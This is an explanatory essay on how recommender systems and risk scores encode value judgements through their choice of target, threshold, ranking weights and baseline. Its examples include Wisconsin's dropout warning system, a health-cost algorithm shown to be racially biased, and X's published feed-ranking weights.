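# How recommendation and risk-scoring systems shape human choices, and how designers can assess whose values they amplify

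## What recommenders, risk scores and automation rules do to a decision

Recommender systems, risk scores and automation rules are software that organisations use to arrange the options people choose from, inform the people who decide, or decide in their place. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for decisions about release before trial. By 2015, more than half of US public schools had some form of software for predicting which students would drop out, according to Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Before any such system can be built, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and that definition may or may not match what the organisation,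 its users and the people affected care about, depending on the system.

A *recommender system* selects and orders items, such as posts, films or courses, for a particular person. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommendation from search because a recommender can suggest items when the user has typed nothing. The definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *General Provisions* reproduces, also covers the ordering of search results. *Lecture II* (Lazar, 2024), a philosopher's account of how platforms distribute attention, divides recommendation into filtering, which reduces an enormous stock of items to a shortlist, and ranking, which orders the shortlist. On a video app's home screen, both happen before the viewer chooses anything, so she chooses freely but only from the dozen videos shown.

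A *risk score* is a number or category estimating how likely a person or case is to have a stated outcome. Lenders use such scores to assess loan applications. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes an algorithm that predicts how likely an applicant is to default. The firm may advise its staff to refuse applicants whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, but an employee often makes the final decision. The score changes how the employee judges the case, though the options are still to lend or to refuse.

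An *automation rule* turns data or a score into an action without anyone judging the case afresh. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on the ethics of these systems, gives the example of an employer that sets minimum qualifications for a job and has software reject every applicant who lacks them. The rule sets the default, so the rejection goes out and stands unless somebody reopens the file. The chapter also describes an automated system that determined whether ill people were eligible for a state-provided caregiver. The assessor recorded on the form that one person had no foot problems, because that person was an amputee. Somebody deciding the case by hand could have taken the amputation into account, but the software had only the form entry about foot problems.

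### One case from data to decision

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Around 90% of the state's students finish high school in the expected four years, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. Knowles, who worked on the system, writes in *Of Needles and Haystacks* that it was meant to tell schools, early enough to leave time for individual help, how likely each student was to graduate. Several steps lead from a student's records to that help, and at each one somebody makes a value judgement, even if nobody calls it that.

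The model uses over 40 features of each student and school, including race, family income, exam results and school size. Its designers used only records that the state already required, according to the abstract of *Of Needles and Haystacks*. This spares schools extra work, but it also means the model cannot use anything the state never recorded about a child. Deciding which facts to use, and whether to include race or income, is a value judgement.

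Developers next choose the *target*, the recorded quantity they train a model to predict. Wisconsin chose on-time graduation. A target is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody measures directly. Here the goal is presumably something like a decent education, but the target treats a student who takes a fifth year to graduate the same as one who leaves for good. Choosing the target is probably the most important judgement, since every later step depends on it. The target can also have *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded target and the true outcome it stands for. This is a much smaller problem for graduation records than for arrest records, the textbook chapter's example. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police are selective about whom they arrest, so a model that predicts arrests well may predict crime badly.

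Even the prediction step, which looks purely technical, requires someone to decide which errors are tolerable and who may bear them. The model uses the records of earlier students to produce a continuous score for each current one, but models make errors, and those errors affect some groups more than others. Perdomo and colleagues found that the Wisconsin predictions were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, and that this difference could lead the system to put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk.

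A *threshold* is the score at which the action taken on a case changes. The department used thresholds to divide continuous scores into risk categories. Over the following decade, nearly 97% of the students in the low-risk group graduated on time, as did 70% of those in the high-risk group. A stricter cut-off would have labelled fewer of these high-risk graduates but missed more of the students who went on to drop out. Deciding which mistake is worse requires a value judgment, however much data is available.

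The next step is to decide how to present the score. The department published the results on an online portal at the start of each school year. Administrators could choose whether to log on, and those at about two-thirds of schools did so regularly. Designers decide how much the score should count when they choose whether staff see a probability or a category, and whether staff have to look at it.

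Finally, a person decides. The main users were school counsellors, who sorted through each new group of ninth-graders. The department recommended, but did not require, that they start with the high-risk students. This was a *recommended action*, advice to a decision-maker to do a particular thing, which is distinct from the prediction behind it. A counsellor who started with other students would have made an *override*, a human decision that departs from the recommended action. The school decided what help to offer.

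Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation must cover every step from prediction to decision support to final decision to outcome, because introducing a model amounts to a change of policy. The Wisconsin case supports their argument. The risk scores sorted students accurately, but when Perdomo and colleagues compared students just either side of the threshold, they estimated that being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, which is consistent with no effect.

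A video or social feed follows much the same path. The data are mostly past behaviour, and the targets are usually forms of *engagement*, meaning recorded user behaviour such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Instead of applying a threshold, the system puts items in order by score. To compute each score, it multiplies each predicted action by a number called a *ranking weight*. The user then taps an item or scrolls past it. Much of the value judgement lies in which actions are chosen and how much weight each one gets. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the most significant criteria behind their suggestions and the reasons for their relative importance. Stray and colleagues doubt that outsiders learn much from this, because a real recommender has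 hundreds of major interacting components and it is unclear which of them are the "main parameters".

### Four settings for a decision

How much a score matters depends on what comes with it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), a study of bail judges in Kentucky, distinguishes four settings, from least to most reliant on algorithms. Here is how they would apply to a loan.

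1. *No algorithmic information.* The loan officer reads the application and decides.
2. *Prediction only.* The officer also sees an estimate of the applicant's risk of default, and makes of it what she will.
3. *Prediction with a recommended action.* The firm adds advice to refuse applicants whose risk exceeds a cut-off. The officer can override it.
4. *A rule that decides alone.* Software refuses those applicants, and no officer looks at the file.

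People often conflate the second and third settings under the single word "algorithm". Albright argues that a recommended action requires "a normative mapping from predictions to actions", and that many different mappings fit the same predictions. Two banks could buy the same model and give their staff opposite recommendations about the same applicant. Both could be reading the model correctly but tolerate different levels of loss, or disagree about who ought to get credit.

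Wisconsin's system belongs in the third setting, though its recommendation was mild. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) examines an example of the fourth, a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised failures to appear in court by 3.3 percentage points, with a small and statistically insignificant effect on rearrest. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how many more missed hearings to accept for a given reduction in detention, and that decision applies to every case the rule covers.

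Researchers have often compared human decisions (the first setting) with machine decisions (the fourth). Albright notes that this comparison is rarely the relevant one in high-stakes work, because a person usually still makes the final decision.

### Three senses of "values"

Stray and colleagues borrow a definition of values as what people "consider important in life". This is a sensible starting point, but writers on these systems use quite different evidence for what people consider important, and the results may not agree.

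*Stated values* are what people or organisations say matters to them when asked or when they set policy. Wisconsin's stated value was to narrow the gaps in graduation between groups of students. A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what someone does. If a user says in a survey that he wants to follow the news but spends his evenings on celebrity gossip, his stated value and revealed preference conflict, and it is not obvious which a feed should serve. Most recommenders learn from behaviour. Stray and colleagues list the familiar objections to relying on it: people have trouble with self-control, some are addicted, some choose without knowing the alternatives, and the meaning of a choice depends on its context. They recommend that platforms also ask users what they want.

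A system's *implied weights* are the relative importance of people and outcomes that would make its observed choices consistent. Suppose a school tutors only students whose predicted chance of not graduating is above 20%. Of every five students at that threshold, one will fail to graduate without help and four will graduate anyway. The threshold makes sense if the school considers one preventable failure four times as bad as tutoring one student who did not need it, though nobody there may ever have considered that ratio. If the school instead had 50 tutoring places and filled them starting with the students at highest risk, the 20% threshold would reflect the number of places and would be little evidence of how anyone weighs the two mistakes.

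Rules that people wrote by hand also have implied weights. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how housing assistance is allocated in the United States. They found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities may have intended this, but they seldom gave reasons, so an outsider can work out the weights from the rule without knowing whether anyone would defend them.

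### Whose values

A recommender's users are the people it selects things for. The word "user" is misleading for a risk score, because an employee uses the software and the people it scores may never see it. Liu and colleagues call the people scored decision subjects. They typically far outnumber the decision-makers, and can "only respond, appeal, or contest" what the decision-makers do.

Front-line staff, such as judges, counsellors and loan officers, have interests of their own, including avoiding blame. McKay observes that a bad loan is a visible mistake, whereas nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the safe course for the employee may be harsher than the employer or the public would want. The organisation that adopts the system has its policy to carry out and often a budget to protect. Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy one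 from a vendor, who has usually developed it for another population or purpose. They then acquire the vendor's choice of target along with the software.

The public also has a stake, including people who never use the system. Stray and colleagues count non-users among a recommender's stakeholders, along with content producers, who depend on it to find their audience. A defendant's neighbours have a stake in a bail decision, and so do the taxpayers who pay for the jail. When somebody claims that a system "reflects our values", it is fair to ask which of these parties "our" includes and what "values" means.

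### Amplification and its baseline

Critics often say that a system amplifies certain voices or interests. *Amplification* is how much more exposure or priority a system gives something than a stated baseline would, so the word has no definite meaning without the baseline. For example, suppose cooking videos make up 2% of all the videos on a platform, 6% of what a certain user would see in a *chronological feed* (posts from followed accounts, newest first), and 4% of what she sees in the platform's ranked feed. The ranked feed doubles their share compared with all available videos, but cuts it by a third compared with the chronological feed.

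Amplification also has no natural baseline. Lazar wonders whether every post on a platform is amplified, compared with the reach it would have had on a private server. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, point out that the total stock of content is a poor baseline, because a spammer who floods the platform increases the stock and so can lower his own measured amplification while reaching more people. A chronological feed made sense as a baseline for Twitter, which kept 1% of its users on one after 2016 and so gave researchers a real control group. But such a feed rewards accounts that post often, and on Spotify or YouTube a list of every new item would be useless. A textbook algorithm or last year's version of the same system could also be the baseline, but neither is neutral. Stray and colleagues recommend stating how many per cent more reach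 the content had under one named system than it would have had under another.

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) takes each user's own history as the baseline and counts recommended items that carry content warnings. In one of its two datasets, picking items at random amplified the warnings most, even though random selection is about as neutral as a procedure can be, and the personalised recommender amplified them least. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) compares a simulated recommender with no recommender. Simulated users who chose according to their preferences consumed less extreme material with the recommender than without it, although blindly following its suggestions would have led them towards niche content. The finding therefore also depends on whether a study measures what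 the system recommends or what people consume.

Risk scores need a baseline just as much. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that the value of Wisconsin's predictor depends on how much better it identifies students at risk than existing policies do. Perdomo and colleagues tried a simple alternative that used only facts about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that, across the range of effects their study found plausible, targeting help by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as targeting it by individual scores.

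## Choosing what to predict when the goal is hard to measure

Wisconsin could train its model on graduation because schools already recorded who graduated. Many other goals are not recorded in this way. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but its database has no column for "need", so the developer has to choose a proxy. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, distinguishes the ideal target, what a model should predict, from the actual target, the variable it does predict.

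Developers can only train a model on data that someone has collected, so the available data often determines what the model predicts before anyone has discussed the choice. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of predicting who will do well in college. A developer might use students' first-year grade average, which colleges have on file. But this measure favors students who take easy courses over equally able students who take hard ones, and few colleges would define doing well that way.

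Choosing what to predict can be difficult even when the aim is quite precise. Doctors understand acute coronary syndrome, the condition behind heart attacks, as a blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) points out that a developer still has to choose which variable the model predicts. It might be the level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, or a certain pattern on an electrocardiogram. Untested patients have neither on record. Obermeyer suggests asking how one would get the data with an unlimited budget. The answer may be impractical, but it clarifies what the convenient variable is meant to represent.

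### The health-cost study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and places are limited because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

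Ideally, a hospital would give the places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer then used total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for need, so the system predicted who would have the largest bills instead of who would benefit most.

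The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

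The model predicted its actual target, spending, well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, childcare or time off work. The researchers also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less, and a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to score a Black patient lower than an equally sick White patient, as this one did even though it didn't use race as an input.

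To gauge the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, one by one, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the disparity but doesn't forecast what a better model would achieve, because the simulation relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance.

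### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, the table shows how much of each outcome the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for and how many of those patients were Black.

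| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, though the models differ only modestly in how well they find sick or expensive patients. A developer who compared only their accuracy might therefore think the choice of target matters little. Even 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, as expected when a model has to work without hindsight.

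Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, so they had a chance to correct for the target. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures is well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. In this hospital, changing the target would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' review did.

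The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on the result in a later version. The result is good evidence that a new target can repair the scores, but it does not show that patients received better care.

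Cost was the industry's usual target at the time. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used scores by how accurately they predicted cost. The study's researchers have since worked with dozens of health organisations, and the *Playbook* reports that bias came far more often from the wrong target than from poor accuracy for a particular group. One example is the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to decide whom to see first. The index depends partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, which varies with race and insurance. At one large medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the index caught these better in White patients than in Black patients.

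Slides from the same team, *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, report bias "almost everywhere we looked". But the team looked at organisations that worked with it, which are not a random sample, and several entries in its list of biased tools are suspicions for an organisation to check rather than measured disparities. The mechanism is well established, but it is much less certain how common it is across the industry.

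### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. Suppose an organisation wants to know B but has records only of A, and A understates B by more for one group than for another. As a model gets better at predicting A, it reproduces that gap more closely.

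They consider bias from choosing the wrong target harder to detect than other kinds. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and works less well on Black patients, but comparing its readings with patients' true oxygen levels reveals the errors. A model that predicts the wrong target passes the standard test, because the test compares its predictions with records of that same target.

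Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, put this formally. Let s be the best possible prediction of the proxy, using everything known about a person, including group membership. Let Y be the true outcome. The proxy is biased if people in groups a and b with the same s still differ, on average, in the true outcome:

E[Y | s, a] ≠ E[Y | s, b]

A developer who notices that a model predicts cost poorly for Black patients might try to fix this by fitting a separate model for them. If cost is a biased proxy for health, the separate model can make the scores less fair with respect to health, because it reproduces the gap in spending more accurately.

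Their analysis also clarifies what a second measure can prove. Suppose that blood pressure depends on health and that race affects it only through health. If Black and White patients with the same score differ in blood pressure, they must also differ in health. But they may differ in health even if their blood pressure is the same, because blood pressure reflects only part of it. This is a good reason to use several measures, as the health-cost study did. Those measures are still imperfect because, as the *Playbook* acknowledges, clinics diagnose and measure only the patients who come in. If sick Black patients come in less often, a count of diagnoses probably understates how sick they are, and the true gap may be larger than the study found.

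*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument beyond health care to recommender systems, whose designers predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences.

Developers may have chosen to predict cost because, as Mullainathan (2021) suggests, people often use "utilisation" and "health" as synonyms. If so, some developers may never have noticed that they were making a choice, and more sophisticated statistics would not have helped them.

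### When more data make a score worse

Developers who have to predict a proxy can't always compensate by adding more data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to include every available input can fail under label bias. That advice assumes that each extra input will either improve the predictions or do no harm.

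The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime in the risk scores judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It cites research in Seattle, which found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same.

In an invented example, a heavily policed neighbourhood and a lightly policed one each have 100 frequent offenders and 100 occasional offenders. In one year, police arrest 90 of the frequent offenders and 50 of the occasional ones in the heavily policed neighbourhood. In the lightly policed neighbourhood, they arrest 50 and 10. The next year, everyone behaves the same way and faces the same chance of arrest.

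| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested in the first year | 140 | 60 |
| How many of them police arrest again | 106 (76%) | 26 (43%) |
| How many of them are frequent offenders | 90 (64%) | 50 (83%) |

A model that uses only the first year's arrests gives all 200 people the same risk of rearrest, 66%. If the developer adds neighbourhood as an input, the model predicts rearrest more accurately, giving a risk of 76% in the neighbourhood with more police and 43% in the one with fewer. But the people with the higher score are less likely to be frequent offenders. Occasional offenders seldom get caught where there are few police, so an arrest there is stronger evidence of frequent offending.

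Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome (crime in the example), Y′ the proxy (rearrest), X the inputs already in the model (the record of past arrests), and Z a further input that enters the model linearly (the amount of policing). Leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y if, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. The same holds if Z is uncorrelated with Y among people with the same X.

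The loss of accuracy can be large. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulate a population in which policing, behaviour and arrests are all standardised, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and every other link in the simulation has the strength they use, 0.4. The formulas in their supplement imply that adding neighbourhood to the model reduces the typical error (the root mean squared error) in predicting arrests from 0.975 to 0.914, but raises the error in predicting crime from 0.989 to 1.068. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1, so on this measure the model that includes neighbourhood predicts crime less accurately than the average does.

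Including neighbourhood does help if people in heavily policed areas really offend much more than others with the same record. The researchers tested this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate the offences, because nobody has a record of every crime. The better model depended on what they assumed about neighbourhood and offending. More inputs also help, as usual, when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise. Developers therefore need some theory of how people come to have arrest records, because they cannot tell from the records alone which inputs to use.

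Health data allow a more direct test, since they include later illness as well as later spending. Using a synthetic version of the hospital records from the health-cost study, the researchers trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The *Playbook* advises organisations to focus on the target rather than the inputs, on the grounds that a biased target will produce a biased model whatever its inputs. That may well be right, but the choice of inputs can evidently affect how biased the model is.

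### Whether cost is what the organisation wants

A hospital manager might reply to critics that the score is meant to predict cost, so cost isn't a proxy for anything and there is no label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice, since one aim of the programme is to save money.

This reply works for some uses. An insurer setting next year's budget should predict total spending, and a model trained on total spending does that best. But the stated goal of this score was to find patients with complex health needs. Even a manager who cared only about money should focus on how much the programme could save. A patient due for an unavoidable operation will be expensive, but extra appointments with a nurse will not make the operation cheaper.

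According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost therefore seems to be a poor proxy even for the payer's own interest in saving money, and avoidable cost looks like a better target. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of avoidable costs in its top group, against 18.7% for the total-cost model, and it raised the Black share of that group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

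Some conflict would remain. The model trained on chronic conditions selected even more Black patients but captured less of the avoidable cost. An insurer that preferred savings and a patient who preferred health could agree on every number in the table and still want different targets. Better measurement would not resolve their disagreement, because it would be about values.

Need is also only a proxy for benefit. *Predictive vs Causal Targeting of Social Interventions* examines policy areas where researchers had run randomised trials and finds that risk predictions were "at best a noisy proxy" for the effects of helping people. A care programme may be unable to help the sickest patient but could prevent a crisis for a somewhat healthier one.

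### Suppose the prediction were perfect

A designer can test a proposed target by asking whether the organisation would accept it if prediction were perfect. If a hospital could predict every patient's medical bills perfectly, would it give its extra nurses to the patients with the largest bills? Someone with severe diabetes who cannot get to a clinic might have small bills and so receive no help. If the hospital finds that unacceptable, it needs another target, because a more accurate model of cost will not solve the problem.

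The question sets accuracy aside, so a nurse, a patient or a board member can answer it without knowing statistics and before anyone has built the model. They do need to know what the organisation will do with the score. A clinic with a perfect forecast of which patients will miss appointments might offer those patients lifts, and would then want the forecast to include people who have no transport. If the clinic used the same forecast to double-book their appointments, it would be making people wait because they lacked a car.

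Arrest does poorly on this test. A judge who could predict arrests perfectly would detain some defendants partly because of where the police patrol, and would release others whose crimes nobody would notice.

The think tank Brookings proposes a related test for regulators, which is whether the algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. An auditor can work from the scores without seeing the code, but someone still has to measure the ideal target. An algorithm that passes either test can later fail it, because some proxies get worse once people respond to them.

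An organisation may have to use a flawed target because it has no better data. In that case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people, even if the group is too small to train a model on. The organisation can then see which inputs bring the scores closer to that outcome and which take them further away.

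## How a feed ranks posts, and what its weights amplify

A hospital's risk score usually predicts one thing, such as next year's spending, while a social feed's ranking system can predict dozens of actions at once, including whether a user will like, reply to, share, hide or report a post. The feed's designers have to decide how much each prediction should count. Platforms seldom publish those decisions in detail, but in 2026 X (formerly Twitter) released much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can now follow a post through most of the process.

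### From thousands of posts to 35

When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, a step called retrieval. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches for posts by everyone else. Phoenix converts the user's past activity into a list of numbers, and each post into another. For each post, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, then retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Past engagement therefore shapes the feed before ranking begins, and a post the system does not retrieve cannot appear, whatever the ranking weights are.

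The system then filters the candidates, removing duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts the user has muted. A second filter, after ranking, removes content such as spam and gore. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, reports that this second filter applies 26 more checks to strangers' posts than to posts from followed accounts. One of the stricter checks is a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches some innocent posts. X evidently thinks it worse to hide an innocent post from someone who follows its author than from someone who doesn't, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing the threshold for a risk score.

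Next, the ranking model estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions on each post. The description from May 2026 lists 15 actions, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the code from August, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from its Grok language model. Its predictions for a post depend on that post and the user's history, but not on the other candidate posts.

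Finally, the system combines the predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. According to JOPR, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50, and shows about 35.

### The scoring formula

X gives the formula as follows, with w for the ranking weight and P for the predicted probability of an action:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

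The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company sets the weights. X says in its description of the system that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", but this refers to the inputs used to judge relevance, and people still decide how much a reply counts relative to a like.

An invented example with only two actions shows how much the weights matter. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. She has a 3% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying. A like has a weight of 1.

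| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 10 | 0.150 | 0.230 |

If w is the weight of a reply, B ranks above A once w exceeds about 4.7, because 0.03 + 0.02w is then greater than 0.10 + 0.005w. The order can change even if the posts and the user's tastes stay the same. The model's predictions could be perfect at both weights, so testing their accuracy would not help anyone choose between the two orders.

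The formula also gives replies the same weight regardless of why the user writes them. If A is a photograph of a friend's new baby and B insults the user's political party, most of the replies she might write to B would be objections, but they would count as much as congratulations on A.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. If X doubled every weight, every score would double and the feed would stay the same. A large weight may also have little effect. If the user were equally likely to share every post in the pool, the weight of a share would not change the order, however large it was.

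### Which weights X has published

Twitter first released ranking code in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitters open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reported the weights in the accompanying documentation. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75, so a reply counted 54 times as much as a like. These weights are now out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* noted that the company soon changed the file, and warned that platforms often adjust such weights. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the company then did not publish the regular updates it had promised.

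The May 2026 release gave the formula for the new system but no values for its weights. On 13 August, X added a configuration file with working values, which Antipov (2026) set out in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Some of these values are listed below.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
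| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not counts of likes and reports. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With weights of 0.5 for a like and -234 for a report, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023. X's developers explained how the weights work in a note they added the day after some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. They also wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

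With these weights, post A in the example scores 0.075 and post B scores 0.115, so B comes first. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will choose "not interested" on B, B's score falls to 0.072 and A comes first again. The order can therefore depend on whether the model's predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from zero.

The developers say they chose the weights partly to compensate for how often people take each action. A rare action needs a large weight to have much influence, so link-copying's place at the top of the table doesn't necessarily mean that X values it most. To work out how much X rewards replies, an outsider would need to know how common they are as well as their weight.

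After the sum, X makes several adjustments that have nothing to do with predicted engagement. According to JOPR, an author's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. It also selects a varied set of posts, even though this lowers the total score somewhat. X's designers wrote these rules to give newcomers a chance and make prolific authors leave room for others, so the feed pursues more than engagement.

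The August release does include working weights, but they soon went out of date. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the releases, reports that by early December X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick describes the second change as a larger penalty, but relative to a like the penalty shrank, from about 86 times the weight of a like in August to about 79 times. Mick and JOPR both used AI tools to read the code, so some of their finer details may be wrong, though their August figures agree with Antipov's where they overlap.

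Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade those systems. X let outside specialists review the code before the release. But readers of the code cannot confirm that X's servers use the same settings for every user, and Antipov notes that some settings for new authors vary between experimental groups.

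Wiedemann's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes the code as less transparent than it first appears. It reports that earlier versions visibly favoured posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. A transformer now selects the posts, and any preferences it has learned are spread across its many parameters, where nobody can find them by reading. In the weights table, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like. Researchers have to look at real feeds to find out whether that favours birthday greetings or insults.

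### Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one

A researcher can measure amplification by collecting a user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment and comparing their contents, with the chronological feed as the baseline. An outside researcher needs only willing users and a browser extension to do this.

Comparing a user's ranked feed with the latest posts from the accounts she follows takes account of whom she chose to follow. If angry posts get more likes than calm ones, the system may be promoting them, or many people may follow angry accounts. But if her ranked feed is angrier than those latest posts, her choice of accounts cannot be the whole explanation.

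The method measures the combined effect of everything the system does. Unlike a chronological feed of followed accounts, a ranked feed may include strangers' posts, and it may also include older ones. If the ranked feed is angrier, the cause could be retrieval, the ranking weights or a filter. The user may also want the angrier posts from the accounts she follows, since following an account only roughly indicates which of its posts she wants. To rule that out, the researcher also has to ask her what she wants to see.

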